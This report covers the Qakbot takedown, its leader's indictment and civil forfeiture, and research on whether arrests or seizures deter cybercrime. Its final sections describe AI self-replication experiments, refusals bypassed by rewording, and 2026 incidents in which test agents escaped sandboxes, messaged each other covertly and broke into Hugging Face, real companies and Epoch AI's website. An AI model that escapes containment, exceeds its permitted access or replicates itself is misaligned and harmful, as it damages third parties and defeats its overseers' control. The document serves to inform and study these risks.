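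The Justice Department announced the seizure of $8.6 million. It declined to tell Krebs on Security whether police had questioned or arrested anyone, citing the continuing investigation.

### What the operators lost and what they replaced

The operators lost the network of infected machines for good, as far as anyone has reported. They could infect some of the same computers again with new emails, but they could not simply reconnect to them. They also lost the money in the wallets that the FBI emptied.

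The malware came back within four months, in small numbers. In December 2023 Microsoft reported that someone had emailed a new version of Qakbot to hospitality companies, posing as the US tax authority. Sophos found more new versions early in 2024, so somebody with access to the source code was still working on it. Neither company described anything close to the old botnet. CircleID's *QakBot Named a 2026 Top Malware Threat* found 15 internet addresses that had looked up domains on a list of Qakbot-related sites in December 2025 and January 2026. This is weak evidence of a revival, because many of the domains had legitimate owners and some of the lookups may have come from security researchers.

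Ransomware groups could also find other suppliers. Mandiant reported in 2024 that Black Basta, by then Qakbot's most prominent customer, had switched to other loaders after the takedown.

According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2025), Gallyamov and his associates adopted a method that needed no botnet. They researched a company and chose employees in its IT or administrative departments. Then they launched a "spam bomb", signing those employees up for so many email subscriptions that their inboxes became unusable. One of the group contacted the employees, posing as an IT worker there to fix the problem, and persuaded them to run malicious code or hand over access. Ransomware from Black Basta or another group, Cactus, followed.

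A spam bomb reaches far fewer victims than a loader sent to everyone, and someone has to research and deceive each company. But it leaves police no network of infected machines to redirect, and each successful attack seems to have paid the group better. The Justice Department's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025) traces ransoms that companies in New Jersey, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania paid in December 2024 and January 2025. About 80% of the New Jersey ransom and 70% of the other two went straight to wallets that prosecutors attribute to Gallyamov. Those wallets also received a Maryland company's whole ransom on 24 January 2025.

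Those shares are close to what an affiliate usually keeps after paying a ransomware group for its software, so Gallyamov may have moved from supplying access to carrying out whole attacks with his own team, though he may also have had to pay partners out of the money. In about a month, the wallets received some 56 bitcoin from the four companies' ransoms. This was worth more than $5 million at the time, over half the value of everything the FBI had seized in 2023.

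It is hard to tell how long the takedown interrupted the group's income. Prosecutors list no ransom payments between April 2023 and December 2024, but they list only examples of payments, and the gap begins four months before the takedown.

The FBI then found the new wallets too, and in April 2025 it seized about 31 more bitcoin and over $700,000 in stablecoins, again without an arrest. By then, according to the complaint, the New Jersey ransom had already gone to foreign exchanges in transfers of $40,000 to $50,000, and the Wisconsin ransom had gone through instant exchange services. The amount seized is slightly more than the Pennsylvania and Maryland payments together, so the FBI may have recovered little of the other two.

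TechRadar's *Watch out Microsoft Teams users* describes similar attacks in 2026, in which hackers flooded inboxes and then posed as IT support offering help. The security company BlueVoyant knew of two targets, a Canadian financial institution and a global healthcare organisation. The methods overlap with those of a group that Microsoft has linked to Black Basta, but nobody has established who was responsible or connected the attacks to Gallyamov.

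### The charges against Gallyamov

A grand jury in Los Angeles indicted Gallyamov on 2 May 2025 for conspiracy to commit computer fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 22 May. He could face up to 25 years in prison. The grand jury accused him of leading the group since 2008 under names such as "Cortes" and "Chuck", and of working with associates to cause ransomware infections at hundreds of victims. The earliest victim described in the indictment is a Los Angeles dental office, infected in May 2020.

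The Justice Department's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted in Long-Running Global* said that the accused Qakbot leader was believed to be in Russia and was not in custody. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so prosecutors could not bring him to Los Angeles unless he left the country.

The indictment protected the case against delay. Prosecutors must bring most federal charges within five years of the crime, but if they indict in time, the case can stay open much longer while the defendant is out of reach. Aktulaev, whom Cyprus handed over in 2026, still faces up to 20 years in prison on his 2021 indictment, according to *Russian national facing 20 years for malware campaign that infected 80,000 freelancers* (Greig, 2026).

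Unsealing the charge, like publishing a wanted notice, made travel and business riskier for Gallyamov, but prosecutors lost the chance to surprise him abroad. In 2023 they had kept his name out of the announcement. By 2025 they may have decided that he was unlikely to leave Russia, or that he already knew they had identified him, since the FBI had emptied his wallets twice. They may also have wanted to publicise several cases together. Reddick's *DOJ charges man allegedly behind Qakbot malware* reports that the charges were part of Operation Endgame and that prosecutors unsealed a case against 16 people over DanaBot on the same day.

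Whether a cybercriminal goes to prison can depend more on his location than on the scale of his crimes. Police arrested Volkov in Rome, and he is now in an American prison. He also sold access to company networks for a share of the ransoms, and ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports that he made just over $256,000 from two victims' payments. Prosecutors say that Gallyamov received one payment worth about $2 million in January 2025.

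### Suing the money

In the indictment, prosecutors seek Gallyamov's proceeds, but only if a court convicts him. US federal courts do not begin a trial without the defendant, so criminal forfeiture could leave ownership of the money undecided for as long as he stays in Russia.

Prosecutors therefore also filed a civil suit against the money itself. The defendants are "Virtual Currency and $2,061,517.68 in U.S. Currency", and Gallyamov appears only as someone whose interests the suit may affect. The government has to show that the money probably came from the ransomware scheme or was involved in laundering its proceeds, but it does not have to convict anybody. The laundering claim is useful because the operators mixed ransoms from different victims with money from unknown sources, which makes it hard to trace each coin to a single crime.

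Anyone who claims to own the money can contest the suit. Gallyamov could try, but US law lets a judge reject a claim from someone who is staying out of the country to avoid prosecution in a related criminal case. If nobody files a valid claim, the government can ask for a default judgment. It won one in March 2026 for cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen, according to Mealey's *Forfeiture Order Issued In Suit Over Alleged North Korean ‘Cryptocurrency Heist’* (2026). The court still checked that the government had given proper notice of the suit.

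The government says it wants to return Gallyamov's money to victims, as it has done in smaller cases. The Justice Department's *United States uses civil asset forfeiture to recover nearly $1.7M for victims* describes a Virginia case in which the suit gave the government clear title to cryptocurrency that fraudsters had taken. Officials then began returning it to the victim.

The Qakbot suit covers everything the FBI seized in 2023 and 2025. When the government sued, it valued these assets at more than $24 million, far above the $8.6 million it first announced. Most of the difference came from the price of bitcoin, which had roughly quadrupled since August 2023. The $24 million is still less than half of the $58 million in ransoms that the FBI found in the operators' records, which covered only 18 months. The Justice Department has asked victims to send in the date, amount and payment address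 of any ransom they paid.

By December 2026 there were no public reports that police had arrested Gallyamov or that the court had ruled on the money. The Justice Department had not updated its page for victims since the day it filed the suit. The legal news service Law360's case page, *United States of America v. Virtual Currency et al* (2025), listed one article, published the day after the filing. A judge could have issued orders that no journalist covered, but the department usually publicises the large forfeitures it wins.

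## What arrests achieve that seizures do not

New versions of Qakbot appeared within four months of the FBI's takeover of the botnet in 2023. Police had arrested nobody, but an arrest might not have kept the malware away, since other malware has come back after arrests.

An arrest can reduce crime by incapacitating the operator, who cannot easily run a botnet from custody. It can also deter other people who see what happened to him, and it can disrupt the botnet for a time, for instance because nobody else has the passwords. Seizing servers and domains also causes disruption and may frighten some operators into quitting, but it doesn't put anyone in custody.

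### How long the malware stayed away

Malware has come back at very different speeds after police acted against it:

| Action | Arrests | Time until the malware returned |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021: police in eight countries took over the botnet | Two, in Ukraine | About ten months |
| LockBit, February 2024: police seized its main website and servers | Two, in Poland and Ukraine | About a week |
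| Operation Endgame, May 2024: 100 servers and over 2,000 domains, used by Bumblebee, SmokeLoader and other loaders | Four | Bumblebee: about five months |
| Lumma, May 2025: Microsoft and US authorities seized or blocked about 2,300 domains | None | A few weeks |
| Operation Endgame, May 2025: 300 servers, used by DanaBot, Bumblebee and five other kinds of malware | None announced; 20 warrants | DanaBot: about six months |
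| Operation Endgame, November 2025: over 1,000 servers, used by Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | One, in Greece | Unclear |
| Operation Endgame, June 2026: 326 servers and 142 domains, used by StealC and others | 20 warrants | StealC: within five months |
| Operation Endgame, November 2026: 235 servers and 257 domains, used by StealC, Gootloader and a third service | None | Too early to tell |

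Emotet, a loader that Europol called the world's most dangerous malware, stayed offline longest. Police redirected its infected computers to their own servers and sent them a file set to remove the malware in April 2021, so Emotet's operators had to start again with no infected machines. They returned that November, when Trickbot began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected. Ukrainian police had detained two people accused of maintaining Emotet's servers, but its leaders were still free.

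LockBit, the ransomware that many affiliates rented, returned much sooner. British police and their partners seized its website on 19 February 2024, and police arrested one man in Poland and another in Ukraine, according to Sophos' *LockBit*. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group resurfaced a week later. But the average number of LockBit attacks each month in Britain fell by 73% after the operation, according to Dark Reading's *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving*.

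Domain seizures only briefly disrupted Lumma, a program that criminals rented to steal passwords. On 19 May 2025 US authorities seized two domains that its customers used to log in. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the authorities seized those a day later. Microsoft had also obtained a court order against about 2,300 domains. Nobody arrested the main developer, whom Microsoft believed to be in Russia. The security company Trend Micro reported that by July Lumma was almost as active as before.

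Operation Endgame has targeted some malware more than once. The security consultancy S-RM (2025) counts four arrests in the first round, in May 2024. By that October, the security company Netskope had seen Bumblebee spreading again. Freed (2025), in *Law Enforcement Action Targets Ransomware Operators*, reports that police targeted it a second time in May 2025, along with Qakbot, DanaBot, Trickbot and three others. DanaBot was back that November, according to the security company Zscaler. Breached.company (2026), a news site, lists 20 arrest warrants for the June 2026 round.

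Arrests made no obvious difference to how quickly the malware returned. But few of those arrested were in charge, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens when police lock up a leader. Police did catch the alleged leaders of Kelihos and 911 S5, but they moved against each network at about the time of the arrest, so the effect of the arrest is hard to separate from that of the takedown.

The date of a botnet's return is also a crude measure, because a handful of new infections counts the same as a full recovery, but no agreed alternative exists. Wilde and Landi cite the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who points out that nobody thinks laws against theft are useless just because people sometimes rob banks.

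### The market for flooding attacks

Researchers have measured the effects of police action most carefully in the market for booters, the small services that sell flooding attacks. Customers pay around $10 to $20 a month and mostly use booters to knock other players out of online games. Many booters don't need a botnet. They send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim.

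Researchers at Cambridge can count booter attacks that use badly configured servers because they run decoys that look like those servers. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the decoy records the victim's address but doesn't send the flood of traffic. No comparable worldwide count exists for ransomware or stolen passwords.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used the decoy records and the running totals of attacks that booters advertise on their own websites. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks the decoys recorded between June 2016 and April 2019, predicting each week's count from the long-term upward trend and the time of year, since attacks rise during school holidays. They then looked for periods when the count fell well below the prediction and checked whether police had just acted.

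The model uses the logarithm of the number of attacks, so if an event has a coefficient b, there were e^b times as many attacks as otherwise expected. An FBI operation in December 2018 had a coefficient of −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, there were roughly 32% fewer attacks than expected.

Vu and colleagues later studied two more rounds of seizures in a similar way. Together, the two studies cover these events:

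| Event | Arrests | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section | None | 30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018: police shut down Webstresser, then the biggest booter | Four | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018: the FBI seized 15 booter domains | Three | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: the FBI seized 49 booter domains | Seven | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
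| May 2023: US authorities seized 13 booter domains | None reported | Not significant | None |

The longest fall came after HackForums closed its booter section, the main place where booters advertised. The forum closed it after an FBI agent phoned the owner, and no arrest was involved. However, police had arrested four alleged booter operators in the previous two months, which may also have had some effect.

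The fall in attacks was much shorter after the four arrests at Webstresser than after the three in the FBI's operation of December 2018. The FBI took several booters offline at once, including two of the three largest, so customers had fewer places to go. After police shut down Webstresser, its customers could move to other large booters within weeks.

Collier and colleagues warn that other events could have caused some of these falls. Their method also makes coincidental matches more likely, because they found the falls first and then looked for police actions to explain them. But differences between countries support their explanation. Attacks fell in the United States and several European countries after the Webstresser arrests, but not significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police led the operation, they rose by 146%, probably in revenge.

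In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues independently checked the effect of the December 2018 operation, using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary fall, and saw one booter quickly return at a new address. Collier and colleagues note that Kopp's team found a smaller fall, possibly because it did not allow for the time of year.

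Vu and colleagues helped police choose the targets of the December 2022 seizures, ran the web page that visitors saw in place of the seized sites, and had four separate sources of data on attacks. Of the 48 booters that police hit, 25 returned, half of those within 19 hours. Some operators kept spare domains ready, and many gave their customers free days to make up for the interruption. But the new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones.

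Even so, the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, presumably because customers had moved to other booters or found other ways to attack. Christmas may explain part of the fall, since two of the four sources also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when police had seized nothing. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

Police seized the domains of 11 booters in May 2023. All 11 came back, and the seizures had no significant effect on the number of attacks. Nine of the booters had also lost their domains the previous December, and their operators had got better at recovering. About half of the nine had a new site working within roughly an hour of registering its domain.

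The seizures cut the number of attacks only when they came with arrests. This is weak evidence that the arrests made the difference, because the May round, which had no arrests, was also much smaller and did not coincide with Christmas, and most of its targets had already shown they would not give up easily.

### Arrests on their own

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, came closest to separating the effects of arrests from those of seizures. They identified 45 arrests in five campaigns against booters between 2016 and 2018. Three of the campaigns, which included 38 of the arrests, had no statistically significant effect on the number of attacks. The other two were the Webstresser case and the FBI's operation of December 2018.

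Those 38 arrests are weak evidence of what arresting operators achieves, because only four were of alleged operators. The other 34 seem to have come from a single international operation in December 2016 against people who had bought attacks, and arresting customers leaves the booters running. Even for the four alleged operators, the effect of the arrest is hard to separate from the effect of losing the service, because arresting a booter's operator generally took the booter offline as well.

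The same researchers' interviews with booter operators help explain why the arrests had so little effect. Operators outside the United States and Europe thought police were unlikely to reach them. Others thought they were too unimportant to attract attention. When operators heard that someone had gone to prison, they tended to assume he had made mistakes they would avoid.

The FBI's operation in December 2018 frightened several people who managed servers for booters into quitting, although police had arrested only three people. One former manager told the researchers that the risk was no longer worth it for such tedious work. The departures also hurt smaller booters, many of which depended on the larger ones for their attacks. The people who quit were deterred rather than incapacitated, since they were free to carry on. The FBI had announced charges and seized domains at the same time, so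 the study cannot show which persuaded the managers to leave. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier and colleagues had called it an open question whether arrests are needed to reinforce a takedown.

For ransomware, Junger, Abhishta and McCoy designed a study to compare arrests, seizures of leak sites, freezes of cryptocurrency, sanctions and the release of free decryption tools. They count the victims that each group names on its leak site. These counts are an imperfect guide, because a group mainly names victims who refuse to pay. If more victims pay, the count can fall while the group's income rises. The group can also invent victims or relist old ones. The University of Cambridge's *Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups* (2025) measures how much of the time a group's leak site stays online.

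It is hard to tell from counts of victims on leak sites what the arrests of alleged REvil members in November 2021 achieved. The number of new victims reached a record 984 in the last quarter of 2021, fell sharply after the arrests and took about a year to recover. But S-RM (2024) points out that attacks usually drop around Orthodox Christmas. Russia invaded Ukraine soon afterwards, and some criminals in the region then turned to attacking each other's countries.

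Tom Meurs, a doctoral student at the University of Twente, worked with Dutch police cybercrime teams for four years. He found that police interventions disrupted about half of the ransomware groups they targeted, and that the rest usually attacked fewer and less prominent victims afterward, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*. That success rate covers several kinds of intervention, so it doesn't show what arrests add.

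A fall in one group's attacks may also mean little if its affiliates have switched to another group's ransomware, a problem that Duo's *Challenges remain in evaluating ransomware crackdowns* raises about LockBit. To separate the effects of arrests and seizures cleanly, police would have to jail some leaders while leaving their servers running, and seize the servers of others they could have arrested but left free. They have good reasons not to do either deliberately.

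### When crime pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, crime pays when

G > p × L

where G is the gain from the crime, p is the chance of capture and L is the loss that capture brings, including prison, fines and lost income.

Suppose an operator expects to earn $2 million from a botnet over several years and would regard being caught as a loss of $20 million. If his chance of capture over those years is 15%, his expected loss is $3 million, and he would do better to find other work. If it is 1%, his expected loss is only $0.2 million. He breaks even when the chance of capture equals his expected earnings divided by the loss from being caught, which here is 10%.

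Longer sentences do little to close this gap. With a 1% chance of capture, the invented operator would have to value the loss at more than $200 million before he quit. Police could also reduce his earnings by seizing his servers or money, but they would need to cut those earnings by 90% to make him quit. Moving from a country that extradites its citizens to one that protects him can therefore matter more to him than anything a foreign court might do.

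Nobody can put reliable numbers into the formula. Vasinskyi, the REvil affiliate, was sentenced to more than 13 years, which gives some idea of L. To estimate p, researchers would also need to know how many operators police have never caught. The operator bases his decision on his own guess, which may be badly wrong.

In this model, doubling the chance of capture has the same effect as doubling the loss. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. The booter studies fit this pattern, since Collier and colleagues found no sign that longer sentences led to larger falls in attacks.

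They also doubt that booter customers weigh risks in this way. They think many young customers simply believed that buying attacks was harmless and practically legal. Between December 2017 and June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts that told young people in Britain otherwise when they searched for booters. Attacks on British targets had been rising but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before.

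This does not refute the model, because the adverts may have worked by raising young people's estimate of p. But such adverts would probably do little to deter someone who runs a loader for ransomware gangs, because he already knows that his work is illegal and may have a better idea of his chances of arrest than the police do.

### Rivals who take over

The formula describes one person's choice, but an arrest also affects the operator's competitors. If police arrest one operator, his customers need another supplier, so G rises for everyone still in business. Vu and colleagues suggest that individual arrests in this kind of market may be generally ineffective because they help competitors. After the FBI's operation in December 2018, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

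Ransomware groups recruit one another's affiliates. When the FBI disrupted the BlackCat group in December 2023, LockBit quickly invited BlackCat's affiliates to continue their attacks with its software, according to Arete's *Law enforcement actions leave ALPHV/BlackCat scrambling to salvage operations*. Earlier action against DarkSide and REvil had led to new groups called BlackMatter and Haron.

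Some people are harder to replace than others. One booter's staff complained that the service had fallen apart after its server manager left. Programmers may be easier to replace once they have finished most of the code. In August 2024 Israeli police arrested Rostislav Panev, whom US prosecutors accuse of developing LockBit's software, and Israel extradited him in March 2025. LockBit released a new version that September.

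Locking up an operator may achieve most when he has contacts or skills that his colleagues lack. This is plausible for the leader of a large botnet, who may have spent more than a decade winning the trust of customers and launderers. But police have caught too few such leaders to test this idea.

### The cost of being named

Even in a safe harbor, an operator can lose business partners and the freedom to travel when police publish his name. If the invented operator faced a 30% chance of being named and valued the damage at $1 million, his expected loss would rise by $0.3 million to $0.5 million, and the botnet would still be profitable. At the same 30% chance, the damage would have to be about $6 million to change his mind. Some operators may care that much about holidays abroad or a respectable career, but Evil Corp's leaders kept attacking companies for years after the United States named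 them, although the group did decline.

Naming can also damage the trust that a criminal business depends on. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia identified a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as LockBit's leader, "LockBitSupp", and imposed sanctions on him. The United States also charged him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. The person using the nickname denied being Khoroshev. US prosecutors alleged that after the February seizures Khoroshev had offered to help the police in exchange for his competitors' identities. Prosecutors had an interest in publishing this, because affiliates who believed it would wonder what else he might tell the police.

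The National Crime Agency said the number of active LockBit affiliates had fallen from 194 before the February operation to 69. Some may have left because they no longer trusted LockBit, but the sanctions had also made it risky for victims to pay, and the seizures had given police the affiliates' details.

Police have also tried to make customers suspicious of the whole booter market. Around the time of the December 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency ran fake booters that warned people who tried to register. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits over two months, but most had little traffic after about a week. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that their larger purpose was to discourage customers from signing up anywhere, since any booter might belong to the police. On HackForums, where users had once mocked British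 police's skills, more users now talked about the risk of arrest.

Criminals sometimes expose one another without police help. In the autumn of 2025 an anonymous campaign published the personal details of five people it accused of running Lumma. Trend Micro, which suspected that competitors were involved, saw Lumma's activity drop and its customers move to rival programs such as Vidar and StealC. Four months earlier Lumma had taken only weeks to recover from the loss of about 2,300 domains. The exposure does not seem to have hurt Lumma for much longer than that, because Trend Micro saw its activity rising again from late October.

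## When there would be no person to arrest

Exposure, arrest and sanctions work on people. A botnet would leave police with nobody to pursue only if a program kept it running without human help and no human behind it was criminally responsible. Researchers tested parts of the first condition in 2026. In the same year, AI systems broke into several organisations without orders from anyone, which made the second condition a practical question for lawyers and the FBI.

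### Whether a program could keep a botnet going

Malware called worms has long been able to copy itself from one computer to the next without further help from its author, but people still do much of the work behind a botnet. Mirai, a botnet that knocked much of the internet offline in 2016, infected many kinds of routers and cameras. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, explains in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that someone had to adapt the malware for each new type of chip. Administrators also do the tedious daily upkeep.

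An AI agent might take over this work. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it run commands and act on the results over many steps. Many of the most capable models run only on computers their developers control, so a developer can cut off an agent that misbehaves. But anyone can download an open-weight model. An agent that could copy the model file to a hijacked machine and start it there, which researchers call self-replication, would not depend on any company.

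In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining computing resources, obtaining a model's parameters, installing the model on new computers, and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models completed many of the separate steps.

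A year later, agents could do several of the steps in one go. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, describe tests at Palisade Research, a US non-profit. Each agent had to break into another computer, install a model there along with the software it needs, and get the new copy to respond. The researchers counted how often this worked:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
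|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight, copying itself* | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| *Company-run, installing Qwen3.5-122B* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
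| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because only their developers hold their parameters, so they installed an open-weight model instead. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the best agents would probably do better now.

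Qwen3.5-122B refused in most of its runs, and if the refusals count as failures, its success rate falls to 7%. But refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model. The researchers could often avoid them by rewording the request, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

The copies could also make further copies. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. The model spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help, and each copy passed the original instruction to the next. The researchers ended the test while the last copy was still working.

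A chain like this grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before defenders remove it. In a separate set of tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At 19%, each copy would have to attack at least six targets for the botnet to grow, and at 6%, at least seventeen. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that went undetected for a day could probably attack seventeen targets if it could find them.

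Finding suitable servers would be much harder than the tests suggest. Air and colleagues built each target with one simple weakness and no defences, and told the agent which computer to attack. Each target also had a powerful graphics processor to run the model, which few servers on the open internet have. The researchers think finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle in the real world, but they did not test this.

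Most botnets consist of cheaper machines, such as home routers and television boxes. Two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether AI could spread on hardware like this. They concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) that small models may be "months away" from doing so. A small model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in sequence.

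GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence on a simplified network. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for a television box, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device, so no model copied itself. A botnet built this way would depend on the large model's server, much as Qakbot depended on a server at the top of its network.

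It would also be slow. Anthropic's researchers ran a medium-sized model across 15 real television boxes at once, and it produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. That is roughly a thousand words an hour, and an agent may need to write many thousands of words to break into one machine. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. They based this estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, according to The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about nine weeks at three days per doubling and nearly five months at a week per doubling. The researchers called their estimate rough, since it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet.

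Zhou and Freeman also predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 in these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet.

Some security experts thought the company was overstating the danger. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the post interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration". Running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make," he said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it made sense to consider the possibility after a summer of AI break-ins, but she read the post as more of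 a hypothetical than a prediction. She said nobody yet knew how likely such a botnet was.

Bailey does expect to see self-replicating models. He told Engadget that Anthropic's experiment was weak evidence for them, because the network was simulated and the break-in trivial. He also considers the term "self-replicating" misleading, because a model split among many devices does not put a full copy of itself on each one, as a worm does. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. This would look much like an ordinary botnet with an AI system in place of the operator, and it might have a centre that police could find.

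Other experts disagreed mainly about timing. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models for AI developers and governments, would have predicted the summer of 2027. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that Anthropic's findings matched other recent work but that nobody had independently verified them. That June, Mogensen (2026) reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* on an earlier experiment, a prototype AI worm that its makers hoped would help people prepare for such malware.

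Open-weight models have improved since Anthropic's post. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding software flaws, about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined drew on code the model had memorised, so it may do worse with unfamiliar software.

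A botnet depends heavily on the last ability Black and colleagues listed, staying on computers for a long time. A chain that ran for under three hours and a simulated network of eight devices are weak evidence that an AI system could hold a botnet together for months while defenders tried to remove it. They do suggest that AI systems are no longer far from being able to spread on their own. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, went further in Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?*, a reposted news article, saying that "several breakout events" in 2026 had settled whether AI worms were plausible.

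### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The best documented breakout was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to find a planted flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and send back a secret code as proof. Instead, hundreds of agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for information that would help them with the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

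METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, investigated the attack and published a report in August. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reconstructs the events mainly from that report. Between 30% and 40% of the test's tasks had errors that could make them impossible to solve. OpenAI had also trained the agents to keep trying and rewarded them only for the secret code. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Of these agents, 688 joined the attack.

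OpenAI had a warning beforehand. On 27 June its security system reported unusual activity on the internal network, apparently from agents exploring it. The engineers on duty saw that the traffic came from the tests but let them continue.

Anthropic found three similar break-ins when it reviewed its own tests. It had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company helping to run the tests, the models did have access, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise. One model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed (Android Authority, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, 2026).

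Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins by models under test. In October the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. The problems supposedly came from a benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. About 40 of the agents began probing Epoch AI's live website, though nobody had told them to attack it, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a BleepingComputer report. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on a Google model, which Epoch AI could not confirm independently.

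In all these cases, someone could name the company that ran the agents, often because that company had checked its own records. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* notes that nobody knew about the three Anthropic break-ins until Anthropic looked for them. A less careful or less honest company might have left its victims with an intrusion they could not explain.

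### Knowledge and intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires a prosecutor to prove that the accused person broke into a computer "knowingly" or "intentionally". Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*. If an employee had attacked Hugging Face, their choice of target would have been strong evidence of intent. An AI agent may choose a target too, but a prosecutor cannot charge the agent. American law usually holds a company guilty of a crime based on what its employees do and intend, so prosecutors would still need a person with the required state of mind.

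Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts there would be a person to arrest. He says in the *Los Angeles Times* article "AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?" that there is no sign the AI companies told their agents to enter other networks. He thinks an agent's apparent intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies." Anthropic could point out that it had told its models they were offline, which suggests it believed they were.

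Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless" in how it tested agents. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, so it is easier to prove than intent. But the hacking law gives prosecutors only limited help, because the part that punishes recklessly causing damage applies only to people who first gained access intentionally. A company that carelessly let an agent out has not done that.

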